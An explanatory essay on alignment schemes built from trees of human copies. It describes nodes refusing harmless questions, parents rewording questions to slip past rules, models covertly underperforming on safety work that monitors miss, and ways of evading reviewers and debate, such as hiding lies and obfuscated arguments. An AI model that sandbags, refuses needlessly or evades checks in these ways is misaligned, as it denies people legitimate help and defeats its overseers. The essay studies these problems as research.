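### Reviewers who are also Hugh

A reviewer who opens the researcher's recording reads the same proof he did. If the threat would corrupt any copy of Hugh, it would corrupt every reviewer too, and they would all approve the transcript. The proof might even include a threat against whoever reports it.

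A copy reviewing a reply knows from the start that the colleague who wrote it may have gone wrong, whereas a parent treats the reply as a trusted colleague's work. This advantage could matter a lot for persuasive messages, since a brief warning made the AI agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments almost immune to self-spreading ideas. It is harder to see why it would help against a credible threat, which works even on people who recognize it.

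Reviewers could read the transcript in tiny pieces, so that nobody takes in the whole threat. But they would then lose any knowledge that a person can use only on large inputs, and Christiano acknowledges that a tree of such reviewers wouldn't be universal from the viewpoint of anyone who still has that knowledge.

So the two main safeguards interfere with each other. Christiano didn't think he could drop the reading limits, because he expected people to behave badly when given arbitrarily complex inputs.

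Christiano's fallback was to judge universality from a less informed viewpoint. A commenter objected that the sensible default is not to trust a viewpoint less informed than your own. Christiano answered with an example. Suppose you were convinced that you would expect an AI system to do well if you didn't know much chemistry. He thought you should be pretty happy with that, even though the system might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. For reviewing, the commenter's position seems stronger, since reviewers are there to notice what a less informed person would miss. Christiano considered the difficulty a defect of a preliminary definition, which he expected to replace.

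Reviewers are also short of time. The researcher spent three hours running the prover, but a reviewer with fifteen minutes can only read his conclusions and sample the rest. That will often be enough to find a clumsy lie. But the researcher and the reviewer are both Hugh, so the researcher knows how the reviewer samples and could hide a lie where he is unlikely to look.

### Letting two assistants argue about the question

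Reviewing a node's work comes too late to protect the node from a manipulative question. Saunders suggested to Udell that a debate could screen each question before anyone in the tree reads it. Two AI assistants read the question and argue over whether it is too manipulative for Hugh to see, and a human judge decides from their arguments. One assistant might say that page nine of the supplier's report contains a threat, and the other that the passage is a harmless quotation from a film. The judge could then ask to see five words of the passage. The assistant telling the truth should usually win, because it can point to words that are actually in the report.

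One of Udell's commenters objected that each assistant's best strategy is to convince the judge by any means that works, which is the problem the screening was supposed to solve. The judge would have to listen to two skilled persuaders to avoid a text that usually wasn't written to persuade anyone.

Researchers have tested debate on people and found ways to close several loopholes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes contests in which one person defended the right answer to a physics problem and another defended a wrong one. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had failed at least one easy physics question, so they couldn't work out the answer themselves. Dishonest debaters kept making vague statements and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers' remedy was to save a copy of the debater at each statement and let the opponent ask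 that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. People can't be copied, so in the experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

Copies of Hugh would let reviewers actually question a node, which would be a good way to find out what it meant by an ambiguous answer. Questioning wouldn't expose the researcher, however, because a copy saved before he opened the prover's output would answer honestly but know nothing about the threat, and a copy saved afterwards would lie.

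### A mistake that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for a different tactic. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate, even if both were certain that the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, a quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has factors, but doesn't reveal what they are. Suppose someone claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but finding out which would be a big step towards factoring the number, which is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than running the test. Honest debaters had no similarly easy way to expose the physics arguments.

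They also give a recipe that works for any false conclusion. Suppose a node wants to defend "The grid is safe", which is false. It picks a statement that is hard to settle and about as likely to be true as not, such as "The northern lines never overload." It then makes two claims:

1. The northern lines never overload.
2. If the northern lines never overload, the grid is safe.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If the northern lines never overload, the second claim is false, because its first half is true and its second half is false. If they sometimes overload, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because formal logic treats any "if" statement with a false first half as true. The node can defend each claim in the same way, using another statement that is equally likely to be true or false. This produces four claims, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds, with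 only one false each time. A reviewer with time to check 30 of the 1,024 has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching the false one.

The reviewer can always object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest reviewer can raise the same objection to a sound argument, and sound arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. To side with the honest debater on a single step, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees nearly the same thing: a long argument, a dispute about whether it contains a mistake, and steps that almost always turn out to be correct when checked.

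When asked what this means for trees, one of them replied that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a way of dividing a task that includes questions the model can't answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, you can't always tell whether it divided its task well and got the right answer or divided it badly and got the wrong one. Such a failure doesn't require bad faith. The relay players who left a bug in a long program were all doing their best.

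Reviewers can't avoid the problem by demanding that everything be written down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer through a fairly short computation, while a version that a person could check would be far too long to produce. This is why people want to review only a few branches.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that reviewers can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. The second kind is much easier to check. If a conclusion would fail only when at least a tenth of its steps were wrong, checking 30 steps at random would find an error in a bad argument at least 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, of the time.

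### Betting on where the mistake is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by changing who has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, supports her claim with subclaims. An estimator, Bob, no longer has to say which subclaim is wrong and only gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge directly. Alice wins points if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if he was wrong in the other.

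Suppose that Alice defends the false claim about the grid with four subclaims, and that neither she nor Bob can tell which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so each subclaim has a 75 per cent chance of being true, while the claim about the grid has no chance. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 75 per cent is too low, and a person checks it. She gains 0.25 if the subclaim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. If all four subclaims had been true and Alice had known it, she would have gained 0.25 every time Bob tried this.

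Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works much more generally. However Alice obfuscates, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining from it and needs not much more computation than hers. An honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if she can answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cause only modest doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose 40 of 60 studies found a drug effective. The majority disappears only if at least ten of those 40 are wrong. If each has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, then in the worst case the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on every step of a 40-step chain,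 ρ is 40.

Alice loses when she can find only unstable arguments, even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true conclusions from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. They add that people ought to be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That rule is fair for evidence about a drug, but it would exclude a good deal of careful reasoning about whether a power grid is safe, where one overlooked failure is enough to make a "yes" wrong.

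The guarantees also weaken as arguments get deeper. For an argument d levels deep, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one part in four million. To keep a dishonest prover's winnings below that amount, the estimator could need an enormous computation, because the bound on the computation's size grows with the inverse square of the amount and exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step.

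The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

Barnes was very impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had given. They had always known that a reviewer could stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but they wanted a way to accept the honest ones.

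Copies of Hugh do satisfy one requirement of debate unusually well: the two sides should have similar abilities. But human judgement decides the outcome, and here that judgement is Hugh's. A commenter asked what would happen if judges had a consistent bias, such as rating every gloomy claim as improbable. The reply was that this is a big issue and can spoil the underlying reasoning before the debate adds anything. If every copy of Hugh takes *bravo* as praise, the copy judging the debate will favour whichever side agrees.

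### What AI monitors catch and miss

Developers already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and the results seem to depend on whether the misbehavior leaves visible evidence. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat, but each cheat was visible in the code. By contrast, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors mostly failed to notice when a model did worse work than it could on some safety research and didn't disclose it.

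The second result is more worrying for a tree. A researcher who has turned against the task can look for dangerous failures in the obvious places, find none, and stop early, all without hiding a threat or writing anything false. His transcript would look like that of a loyal colleague who ran out of time. Since everyone in the system runs out of time, a reviewer would have little reason to object.

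### A rulebook, and permission to refuse

Rules might keep nodes away from the work that produces such dangers, so that safety depends less on catching them. Udell suggested giving Hugh a rulebook before anyone copies him. It would forbid him from ever running an unconstrained search over computations for an answer. If asked about politics or decision theory (the study of how agents should choose), he might have to reply that he couldn't answer safely.

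Udell thought this would do more than shift the problem to the designers, because they can forbid whole areas and accept the loss instead of having to identify each danger in advance. He argued that people have thought about a great many things but come across few ideas that turn a careful person against their own goals, so ordinary human thinking must be an inefficient way of finding such ideas. Nothing similar is known about computer searches, so the rulebook should exclude them.

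A strict rule against search would forbid the theorem prover, which searches for proofs, along with much of what makes a tree useful for mathematics and engineering. A rule loose enough to allow the prover would also allow the threat it was meant to prevent.

The forbidden topics may also be ones that people need help with. A commenter asked whether Udell was giving up on AI that helps moral and social progress keep pace with technology, since such progress is inescapably political. Udell thought he was, because people reason hopelessly badly about politics. He thought a tree should stick to research people are good at and help build a better AI system that can deal with politics later. But even the city that asked about heat waves would have to make a political decision about whose streets get shade first.

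Decision theory worried Udell more. He thought the tree would plausibly need to know a good bit of it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The commenter added that rivals may pose such questions whether or not anyone wants to study them. Udell hoped researchers could learn what they needed while avoiding the most dangerous parts, as some people seem to have done already, but he admitted this answer was inadequate.

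The commenter who had imagined Hugh writing "42" to save the world pointed out that a node may break even a good rule if it has a stronger reason to do so than anyone had during training. Some trained models would still obey and others wouldn't, and the training data doesn't determine which. A perfect copy of Hugh would remove the uncertainty about the model but not about Hugh, who has never faced such a reason either. He would also sometimes be right to break the rule, so designers can't simply look for someone who never would.

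Letting nodes refuse questions causes more problems as the tree grows. Even if copies of Hugh very rarely refuse a harmless question, a tree of a billion nodes will contain many needless refusals. If every parent who received a refusal also refused, the root would almost never answer. Parents therefore have to work around refusals, for instance by rewording the question, and a reworded question may get past a rule that was there for a good reason.

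Udell accepted that a tree with these safeguards would be slower, would refuse some questions, and would fall well behind other AI systems. He noted that this could undermine safety if safety depends on careful developers staying ahead of careless ones. The refusals would also be hard to learn from. A parent can't tell whether a refusal stopped a real threat or came from a copy that was nervous without cause, unless someone passes on what the node had read.
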